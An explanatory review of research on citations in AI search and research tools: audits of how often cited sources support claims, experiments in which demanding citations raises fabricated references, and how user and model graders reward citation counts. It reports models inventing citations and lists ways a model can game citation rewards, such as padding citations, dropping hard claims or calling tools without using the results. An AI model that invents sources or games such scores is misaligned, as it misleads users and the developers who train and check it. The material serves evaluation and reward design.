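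On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
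| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat sharply lowers the average recall; the other three products average 65%. Liu and colleagues did not report coverage separately, but they noted that YouChat often left statements uncited, which limits recall. YouChat also had the lowest precision, so low coverage would have been a useful warning about it. Coverage would not have helped an operator choose among the other three, since Bing Chat had the highest precision of the four products but only the third-highest recall.

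Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The averages in the table give the same figure, so the correlation compares four products rather than thousands of answers. The same calculation for recall gives about −0.53, and that too depends on YouChat, since usefulness rose with recall among the other three products.

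The researchers suspect that copying explains the precision result. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which makes a citation likely to support its sentence but doesn't make the sentence relevant. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Liu later told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the most convincing statements deserve the most suspicion, but averages from four products are weak evidence for a rule about individual statements.

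Average recall also varied by type of question, from 63.4% for factual questions with a short answer in Wikipedia to 44.3% for the exam's essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds nothing that answers the question, the product writes unsupported statements.

### Finding the source of a news passage

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave excerpts to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Search Engine Land lists the tools as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. An answer was "completely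 correct" only if all four details were right, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reports on a test in which researchers gave AI search tools a passage and asked them to name the article it came from. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and rarely indicated uncertainty. A program that only counts citations would accept an answer that names the wrong article, because the answer still includes a source. The test doesn't measure how often the tools support their own claims, because the researchers supplied the passage.

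### Research tools that cite thoroughly

In *DeepTRACE* (ICLR 2026), researchers from Salesforce and Microsoft tested nine search and deep research products on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

For each answer, a program builds two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source the tool lists. In the citation grid, a tick means the statement cites the source. In the support grid, a tick means GPT-5 judges that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A citation is accurate if the same cell is ticked in both grids. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it.

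The table shows five deep research products and GPT-5's ordinary web search. Citation accuracy here means citation precision, and thoroughness is how often the tool cites a source for a statement when that source supports it.

| Tool | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
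| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

Across the six tools, the link between more citations per statement and fewer unsupported statements depends almost entirely on GPT-5's deep research mode. The correlation is −0.76 for all six tools but weakens to −0.10, close to zero, when that mode is excluded. Gemini had a quarter as many citations per statement as YouChat but a smaller share of unsupported statements. The two tools with the most citations per statement did, however, have the most accurate citations.

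YouChat cites sources thoroughly, but its statements are poorly supported. To see how this can happen, suppose an answer makes ten statements and its sources support only three. If the tool cites the right source for each of those three, its thoroughness is 100%, even though 70% of its statements are unsupported.

Some of the figures look doubtful. For GPT-5's deep research mode, the paper gives 87.5% for thoroughness, for the share of relevant statements and for the share of necessary sources, and 12.5%, the exact remainder, for unsupported statements. Four separate averages over hundreds of answers would rarely match so exactly, so the best result in the table needs confirmation. Perplexity's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, and about seven relevant statements, almost none of them supported. Both can be true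 only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the program classified as irrelevant. For Gemini, the paper's text gives a citation accuracy of 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%.

Using GPT-5 as the judge adds further uncertainty. In 100 manual checks, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the annotators' verdicts, which the researchers call moderate. They also excluded about 15% of the URLs because the program could not read the pages.

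### Support and coverage in one small agent

Benchmarks often reduce citation quality to one score. DeepResearch Bench, for example, grades reports on 100 PhD-level tasks, and citation correctness is one of its measures. Chaganti (2026) argues in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* that a single score hides two failures, because an agent can support its claims with the wrong sources or cite the right sources for claims they don't support.

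The experiment used a single model, so differences between products could not affect the result. The model had 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. Chaganti made 63 tasks from recent research papers. In each task, the agent received a paper's title and abstract as its question and wrote a cited brief. The paper's own citations served as the reference list. In some runs the agent searched a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, and in others Chaganti gave it the reference papers directly. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the agent could read.

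| Sources | Characters shown per source | Sentences with a citation | Cited claims with support | Reference papers cited | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 48.8% | 44.6% | 40.3% | 17.9% |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 46.2% | 58.1% | 39.6% | 22.2% |
| Supplied | 400 | 36.5% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Supplied | 1,500 | 42.2% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 32.8% |

For each task, trustworthy coverage is the share of cited claims that are supported multiplied by the share of reference papers that the brief cites. Chaganti calls the second share "citation recall", but it counts papers rather than claims.

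When the agent searched for its own sources, showing it more of each one raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the share of sentences with a citation fell slightly. An operator who watched only coverage would have seen a small decline even though the citations had become much more reliable. The agent's choice of papers hardly changed, because the search had found fewer than half of the reference papers and more text from the papers it did find could not make up for the missing ones. When the agent was given the reference papers, trustworthy coverage reached 32.8%, although support was no better than for papers found by search.

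Chaganti also tried repairing finished briefs by dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them or moving their citations. All three repairs raised support, but trustworthy coverage stayed near 19% because the repaired briefs cited fewer of the reference papers.

Longer excerpts helped when support was measured with an NLI classifier, and the result held with a second verifier. The exact percentages depend on the classifier, and a much larger commercial agent may respond differently to longer excerpts.

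### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of every page its overview cited.

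Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. According to one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

Every overview had at least one citation, and the median was eight, so a check for citation presence would have passed all 4,350 overviews that contained an unsupported claim. The number of citations was not much more informative. Overviews about shopping cited more pages than those about hobbies (a median of 10 versus 7), but a smaller share of their claims was supported (about 86% versus 91%, excluding searches for fast-changing information such as trending products).

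The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The program did not read pages on social media and video sites, and more than half of the claims it marked as missing or contradicted were in overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because the forecast had often changed by the time the program fetched the page. As a result, only 48% of claims in the climate category appeared supported.

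The researchers checked 100 of Grok's verdicts by hand, 20 for each of its five labels. All 60 verdicts of missing, contradicted or conflicting evidence were correct, and the two errors among the other 40 both overstated the support. But the annotators worked from the same retrieved text as Grok, so they could not find support on pages that had not been retrieved.

### Health questions and the missing link to accuracy

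*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. The study used HallOumi, a small open classifier, to compare each cited statement with its cited pages.

HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements that it could check. It was stricter than human coders, finding support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, compared with their 67%. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which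 none of the cited pages recommended.

Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Citation coverage was about 75%, counting the cited statements that HallOumi could not judge because some pages were unreadable.

This audit also tested whether citations predict a good answer. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists. The 320 overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and the 3,140 with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among overviews with citations, the share of statements with support had almost no correlation with the score (0.01 overall and 0.06 for short, single questions).

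Support may still be related to accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and a support check examines only what an answer includes. HallOumi also disagreed with human coders on 19% of statements, and errors of that size tend to make a real relationship harder to detect. The comparison of overviews with and without citations did not adjust for the risk or complexity of the questions. Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions, which scored above average, and for complex questions, which scored below simple ones.

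Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may answer largely from memory and find citations afterward. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that Gemini reads its sources and omits much of what physicians wanted. Distinguishing these explanations would require causal tests like those in the previous section.

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that between 50% and 90% of models' medical answers were not fully supported by the sources they gave. This range refers to whole answers, so an answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement counts as not fully supported. Xu and colleagues mistakenly cite it as a share of statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later article on health misinformation, points out that valid links did not ensure full support even when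 the models had retrieved their sources.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The audits differ in what they count, which sources they check and who does the checking.

| Audit | Unit | Compared with | Judge | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Every factual sentence | Pages cited for that sentence | Trained annotators | 51.5% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Relevant statements | Every source the tool listed | GPT-5 | 2.5% to 87.5% |
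| Chaganti | Cited claims only | The source cited for the claim | NLI classifier | 36.7% to 58.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Every claim | Every page the overview cited | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements only | Pages cited for that statement | HallOumi | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each in its own sentence. Six have citations, and the cited page supports the claim in four cases. Of the six claims without a supporting citation, three are supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. Liu and colleagues would report 40% support because they count uncited claims as failures. Agnoli and colleagues would exclude uncited claims and report 67%. Xu and colleagues would report 70% because they accept support from any page cited in the answer. Their rule does not penalize a tool for attaching citations to the wrong sentences,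 although a reader who follows those links will not find the evidence.

The results differ most for health searches. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in health overviews, their best result for any topic, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 56.7% for the same product about five months later. HallOumi's strictness can't explain the whole gap, since human coders accepted only 67% of their sample. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions, which averaged 44 words, were harder. But by HallOumi's count, support was only 52.2% even for the simplest questions, compared with 46.3% for the most complex. The health figure from Xu and colleagues also rests on just 74 overviews of trending searches.

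The size of the unit probably matters more. Agnoli and colleagues' overviews contained about one statement per 41 words, enough for several claims. If a statement combines three claims, each with an independent 89% chance of being supported, all three will be supported only 70% of the time. Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

Change over time is equally hard to measure. The tools may well have improved between 2023 and 2026, but the rise from 51.5% to 89.0% doesn't establish this because the later figure is based on a more lenient rule. To measure improvement, an auditor would have to repeat one method on the same questions. Comparisons within a single audit are safer because the method stays the same, and in those comparisons citation counts were a poor guide to support.

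### Supported claims from poor sources

Support checks don't assess the source itself, so in the museum example, a travel page that a language model wrote from memory could pass as easily as the museum's own ticket page.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for AI-generated pages among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when answering 712 questions that people had asked about politics, health and the environment. All four tools cited AI-generated pages, which made up about 16% of all the sources, though such pages aren't necessarily wrong.

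*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* examined AI Overviews for searches about topics such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. The overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each document's search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the search results.

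The two audits of AI Overviews together show that the overviews cite more credible sites than the first page of search results as a whole, but not more credible ones than the top results. Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public, and found an average of 0.73 for the overviews' sources and 0.61 for everything on the first page. When they compared the overviews with only the top five results, the overviews' sources scored slightly lower. Agnoli and colleagues also used only the top five results, and found that the overviews' sources scored lower on four of six measures, such as whether a page discloses its funding.

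Better sources did not reliably bring better support or better answers. Xu and colleagues found that a site's credibility was largely independent of how well claims were supported. In the health audit, overviews that cited pages with identifiable medical authority scored only slightly higher on physicians' criteria (a correlation of 0.10). Operators therefore need to check source quality separately. They may need to do so in every language they serve, because *Sources of Truth* (2026), which audited ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on mental health questions, found that citation quality was lower when the questions were not in English.

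An AI research tool can cite good sources accurately and still reach a conclusion that contradicts most of the research if it reads only sources on one side. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deep research agent might find one supporting study, search for similar ones and stop before it reaches any counterevidence.

To measure this risk, the researchers gave two open models 200 medical questions, each with a fixed set of about 16 studies, and let the models read for four rounds. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it favored and how strongly. They ran the same searches with the supporting studies listed first and again with the opposing studies first. Changing only the order shifted the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

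A program can't detect this from the finished report, because the unread studies don't appear in it. Xiao and colleagues' correction needs a known set of documents and a log of how likely the agent was to choose each one. The correction reduced the average error by 9.2% on the medical questions. An operator with a closed collection could keep such a log, but on the open web nobody has a full list of the documents the agent might have read.

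## What happens when prompts demand citations and graders prefer them

The audits compared finished products, which differ in many ways besides how much they cite. Isolating the effect of demanding citations requires keeping the model the same and changing only the prompt. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that earlier audits of invented references often used a single prompting setup. But the prompt's wording seems to matter. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes studies in radiology, psychiatry and rehabilitation in which 20% to 70% of references were invented, depending partly on how specific the prompt was.

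### The same models with and without the request

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A "base" model, which hasn't gone through this stage, has mainly learned to continue text.

The questions covered US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works that few others cite, and a third had no correct citation because the work in question did not exist. The models had no search tool and no documents, so they had to cite from memory. Each model answered every question with four prompts:

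- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations, including authors, year, title and venue
- the question with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, without any mention of sources
- the question with an instruction to admit uncertainty about whether a source exists instead of guessing

The third prompt controls for answer length. Longer answers have more room for citations, so asking for citations might lead to more invented ones simply by making answers longer.

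The main experiment collected 43,200 answers from three base models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and OLMo 2) and three later versions of each. A program looked up every citation in public databases, and a language model with web search judged those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented, so an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication.

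The table gives the estimated share of fabricated answers from the post-trained models.

| Prompt | Corrected estimate | Registered estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 34.3% | 31.8% |
| Longer answer | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| At least two citations | 73.8% | 57.3% |

Asking for citations raised the share from 34% to 74% in the corrected analysis and from 32% to 57% in the registered one. Asking for a longer answer raised it by much less. The gap between the two requests was 28 percentage points in the corrected analysis (95% confidence interval 26 to 31) and 13 points in the registered one (11 to 15), so length can't explain the whole effect.

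The registered estimate follows the plan that Naboulsi published before running the models. Under that plan, the language model did not review any citation that the program had found in a database. Naboulsi then checked 20 of these citations by hand and found that 8 were invented. The language model therefore reviewed another 6,852 of these citations, in answers where a missed invention could change the result, and judged 27% to be invented. The registered figures leave out these invented citations, which were most common in answers to the citation prompt.

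The corrected figures also contain errors. When Naboulsi hand-checked 60 citations that the language model had labeled as invented, 12 were real. Such false alarms probably inflate the result for the citation prompt most, because its answers contained more citations that could be mislabeled. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. Naboulsi was also the only person who labeled citations by hand, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

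### More citations, more chances to invent one

Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is invented. If a model invents 30% of its citations and gives one per answer, 30% of its answers count as fabricated. If it gives two per answer and the errors are independent, 51% do, although the model is no less reliable per citation. Across all models, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.87 with the question alone to 1.48 with the request.

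Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in a later analysis of fifteen models. The odds ratio measures how much more the request increased fabrication in post-trained models than in base models, with 1 meaning no difference. The adjustment lowered it from 6.75 to 2.28, and from 3.98 to 1.48 in the registered version of the analysis. A good part of the effect therefore comes from citing more, but the adjustment can't cleanly separate that part from the rest, because the request itself changes the number of citations.

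This distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher. A lawyer who receives a brief with one invented case has a problem whether the model became more careless or just cited more cases.

### The base model that behaved differently

In the three original base models, asking for citations had the opposite effect. Their share of fabricated answers fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the corrected analysis and from 8.7% to 0.7% in the registered one. These models mostly stopped citing anything when the prompt asked for citations, so the drop isn't evidence of greater care.

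Naboulsi later added three models from the original plan: another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen2.5-72B before and after post-training. The results for the post-trained models hardly changed. Fabrication rose from 35% to 75% in the corrected analysis and from 32% to 59% in the registered one, and it was still higher with the citation request than with the length request, by 28 and 13 points respectively.

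The Qwen base model was an exception. Its raw share of fabricated answers rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as in a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The exception doesn't change the finding that asking for citations increases fabrication in post-trained models, the kind most operators use.

### Well-known works, obscure works and works that do not exist

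The prompt's effect also depended on the question. The next table shows the raw shares of fabricated answers for the twelve original models, including the base models.

| Question about | Question alone | At least two citations | Longer answer | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| A work that does not exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

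Asking for citations increased fabrication most for well-known works, where a model had the best chance of recalling a real source. This may be because the prompt required two citations, so a model that recalled one suitable work still needed another. Fabrication was already high for works that do not exist, and asking for a longer answer increased it more than asking for citations did.

The prompt that allowed uncertainty reduced fabrication for all three kinds of question, although Naboulsi found that it helped some models far more than others. It also reduced the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. An operator who monitored only citation presence would have concluded that quality had fallen sharply, even though far fewer answers contained an invented source.

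### Reward hacking or obedience

Naboulsi asked whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. The stand-in here would be an answer that looks well sourced. If people or programs rate such answers highly without checking the sources, training could teach a model to invent citations.

Naboulsi's prediction from this account, that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, failed. The reasoning was that questions about obscure works have a real source, which makes an invented one look plausible, but the model is unlikely to remember the real one. Fabrication on obscure works rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions (4.5% to 49.8% in the registered analysis), but it rose about as steeply for well-known works.

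With twelve models, the experiment had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so failing to detect one was weak evidence against it. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, when a model learns from example answers, before it is trained on preferences between answers. These results don't fit well with the simple explanation that preference training creates the problem.

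A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model asked for two citations will supply two even if it has no way to look up sources. The length control can't rule this out, because it only tests whether longer answers cause the effect. Naboulsi therefore concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

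The main experiment also covered only models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, none of them closed commercial models. In an earlier pilot on one closed model, Claude Haiku, asking for a longer answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did. The study checked only whether the cited works existed, so an answer that cited a real but irrelevant paper counted as free of fabrication.

None of the models could search, which is the largest gap for operators. A system that can cite only retrieved documents can't invent one, but demanding citations may still cause trouble if the model writes its own references. In Kabra and colleagues' tests on a company's documents, both models cited something outside the retrieved set more often when the prompt asked for a citation after every sentence than when it simply asked for citations. Every prompt in those tests asked for citations, so the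 results show only the effect of making the demand stricter.

Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to detect invented citations from the smallest post-trained model's internal values at each citation. The classifier was trained on labeled citations and tested on citations from other questions. Given one real and one invented citation, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than chance on the same citations. An operator who runs an open model could in principle use such a signal, but would first need a set of labeled citations from that model.

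### Users who prefer irrelevant citations

Demanding more citations would do less harm if readers penalized bad ones. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what readers reward in *Search Arena*. On a public website, people typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side, and could vote for the better one. The site collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

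The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another from the differences between them. A positive coefficient means the answer with more of a feature tends to win. The coefficients were 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length.

The study tested whether citation quality mattered, using about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question. A language model split the answers into claims and labeled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the paper's normalized scale, raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

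Miroyan and colleagues found that in some of the "irrelevant" citations, the page was loosely related to the claim, or the claim went slightly beyond what the page stated. A user would have had to read the page closely to notice the problem.

The votes don't show that adding irrelevant citations to an answer would make people like it more. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways, and the researchers describe the analysis as purely correlational. The small sample also makes it less certain that the two values, 0.27 and 0.29, are nearly equal.

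### Researchers who prefer fewer citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern among scientists, using two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. The larger had 12,249 comparisons from a platform that *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for researchers to compare models. The smaller, ResearchQA, had 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them.

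Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity. If *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*, then:

- citation diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An answer with six citations to six different papers scores 2.58, while one with six citations split evenly between two papers scores 1.

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it leads by one standard deviation on a given feature and the other features stay the same. The four model judges voted on the SciArena answers. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

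| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, SciArena | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Researchers, ResearchQA | +11.7* | −6.5* | +21.4* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

Researchers in both collections preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. Because the analysis holds diversity constant, the penalty for count falls mainly on answers that cite the same sources repeatedly, and doesn't imply that researchers dislike answers that draw on many papers. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on both diversity and count would lose about 2 points in SciArena but gain about 5 in ResearchQA.

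The model judges' ratings agreed with the researchers about diversity but differed from one another on citation count. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to rate answers, penalized extra citations heavily, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. Replacing one judge with another could therefore unintentionally change how strongly the ratings favor or penalize citations.

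In ResearchQA, some answers had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or listed references that the text never cited. Researchers penalized these mismatches by about 10 points per standard deviation, but none of the model judges showed a significant effect.

Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists. When they scrambled the words in titles or changed the publication years, all four judges chose the damaged answer less often, by 6 to 20 points. When they swapped the links so that they no longer matched the titles, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was significant for two of the judges. The judges could not open the links, so they reacted to references that looked wrong. A reader who clicked would have been more troubled by the swapped links.

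### Why the two groups of voters may differ

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies used different measures. Miroyan and colleagues describe their count as the number of cited sources. This is closer to the other study's diversity measure, which researchers also liked, than to its total number of citations.

In Search Arena, the number of citations may also have reflected how thoroughly a model searched. The models ran their own searches, and those that consulted more of the web tended to cite more sources. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to a large search and 57.6% when set to a medium one. Users may have preferred the more thorough search rather than the citations themselves. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages, so a longer list of citations did not come from a better search. Hou and colleagues also adjusted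 for length and the amount of unique content in each answer, while Miroyan and colleagues don't describe adjusting for length in their estimates for supporting and irrelevant citations.

The voters also differed. Search Arena was open to anyone, and its 11,650 users came from 136 countries. SciArena's votes came from 102 researchers, who were more likely to recognize the cited papers and notice padding in an answer. Both groups could open the sources, but neither study reports how often they did.

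Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they checked the citations. Participants chose whether to check, so those who were already suspicious may have checked more often. The result still fits the idea that citations persuade mainly people who don't open them.

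The type of question is a less convincing explanation. SciArena's questions were all about research, while only about a fifth of Search Arena's asked for a simple fact, and many of the rest asked for recommendations, practical help or creative writing. But within Search Arena, the preference for more citations was strongest for questions that asked for analysis, which are probably the closest to a researcher's, and was not significant for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. If the type of question explained the difference, the preference should have been weaker for analysis than for practical guidance.

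For an operator, a high rating from the general public is poor evidence that citations support an answer. Experts' ratings are better evidence only if the experts open the sources.

### A grader that sees only the surface

Naboulsi built a grader that never checked whether a cited work existed, to find out what such a grader would reward. The program scored answers on four features: the number of citations, whether their format was correct, whether the author names looked plausible, and whether the journal or court names did. Naboulsi fitted it to answers from the Llama-based models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final version.

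The program preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs, even though the post-trained model invented far more citations. When Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The program was in effect counting citations, since plausible names and tidy formatting had almost no effect on its preferences.

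The test used no human votes, and the OLMo base model was easy to beat on number of citations because it rarely cited anything. The test therefore can't show that real graders choose this way. It does show that a grader that rewards the number of citations and never looks them up could favor the model that invents more sources, even if no particular invented source fools it. A developer could remove much of that advantage by checking whether each source exists before giving credit for it, though a real source that doesn't support the claim would still earn full credit.

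## What models learn when training rewards citations

Naboulsi's grader only compared finished answers. A developer can also train a model on a citation score through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each question. A program scores them, and each update makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Any habit that raises the score tends to become more common, whether or not it makes the answers better supported.

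*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the risk with a simple formula:

- share of correct answers = share the verifier accepts × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Suppose training raises the share of answers the verifier accepts from 60% to 90%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 80%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 30% to 18%, even though the acceptance rate has improved. In the paper's experiments, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, but both rose when only a tenth were wrong. A developer can't tell which is happening from the verifier's verdicts alone.

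### Ways to raise a citation score

The table lists ways a model can score higher without finding better evidence. Researchers have reported some of them, while others only follow from the formulas.

| What the model does | What it raises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cites every retrieved passage | Coverage and recall, usually at the cost of precision | Observed in a close analogue |
| Adds trivial claims with easy citations | Coverage, recall and precision | Follows from the formulas |
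| Merges cited and uncited claims into one sentence | Coverage, if one marker counts for the whole sentence | Follows from the formulas |
| Leaves out claims that are hard to support | Coverage, recall and precision | Follows from the formulas |
| Words claims to match a passage | Recall and precision | Reported, without a rate |
| Calls tools without using the results | Rewards for searching or for correct format | Reported, with one example |
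| Writes more text that looks like a citation | Citation count | Observed |

The last of these appeared in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal model with a reward that favored citations. The number of strings that looked like case citations rose about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. In one test set, a program found 12 case names, all in the correct form. One, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program shortened some names, so *Better Call Reward* cautions against calling any of them invented without checking the full answer and a case database.

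Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites five passages for each, only one of which supports the claim. Every claim has a citation and a supporting source, so coverage and recall are both 1. Only 10 of the 50 citations support their claims, so precision is 0.2 and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.33. A more careful answer cites one passage per claim, and eight of the ten citations support their claims, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 0.8. The padded answer would therefore earn a higher reward than the careful one if the reward were based on recall, but a lower one if it were based on F1.

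F1 does less to discourage citing every passage when most of the retrieved passages are relevant. If four of the five passages support each claim, citing all five for every claim gives a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, which is higher than the careful answer's F1.

F1 can also reward repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques that matched human ones. The model wrote far too many critiques when its reward was based on recall, and eventually began repeating the same critique when the reward was based on F1. In the F1 case, its verdicts got worse as its reward for critiques rose. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition. A model trained on citation F1 could similarly repeat a well-supported claim.

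### Measuring the damage from padding

It is usually hard to tell how much damage a flawed reward does, because nobody can measure exactly what the reward is meant to capture. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where this can be measured exactly. A model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role or the target domain. There are ten features and 124,416 possible combinations of their values, so a program can determine exactly which features mattered and score each explanation with F1. Although the model cites features instead of documents, it can pad its citations in the same way.

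The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model using different verifiers and measured the true score separately. The sufficiency verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the recall verifier checked whether the explanation included the features that mattered. Neither penalized extra citations. The true score was 0.731 before training.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training | Average features cited, start to end |
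|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Language model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
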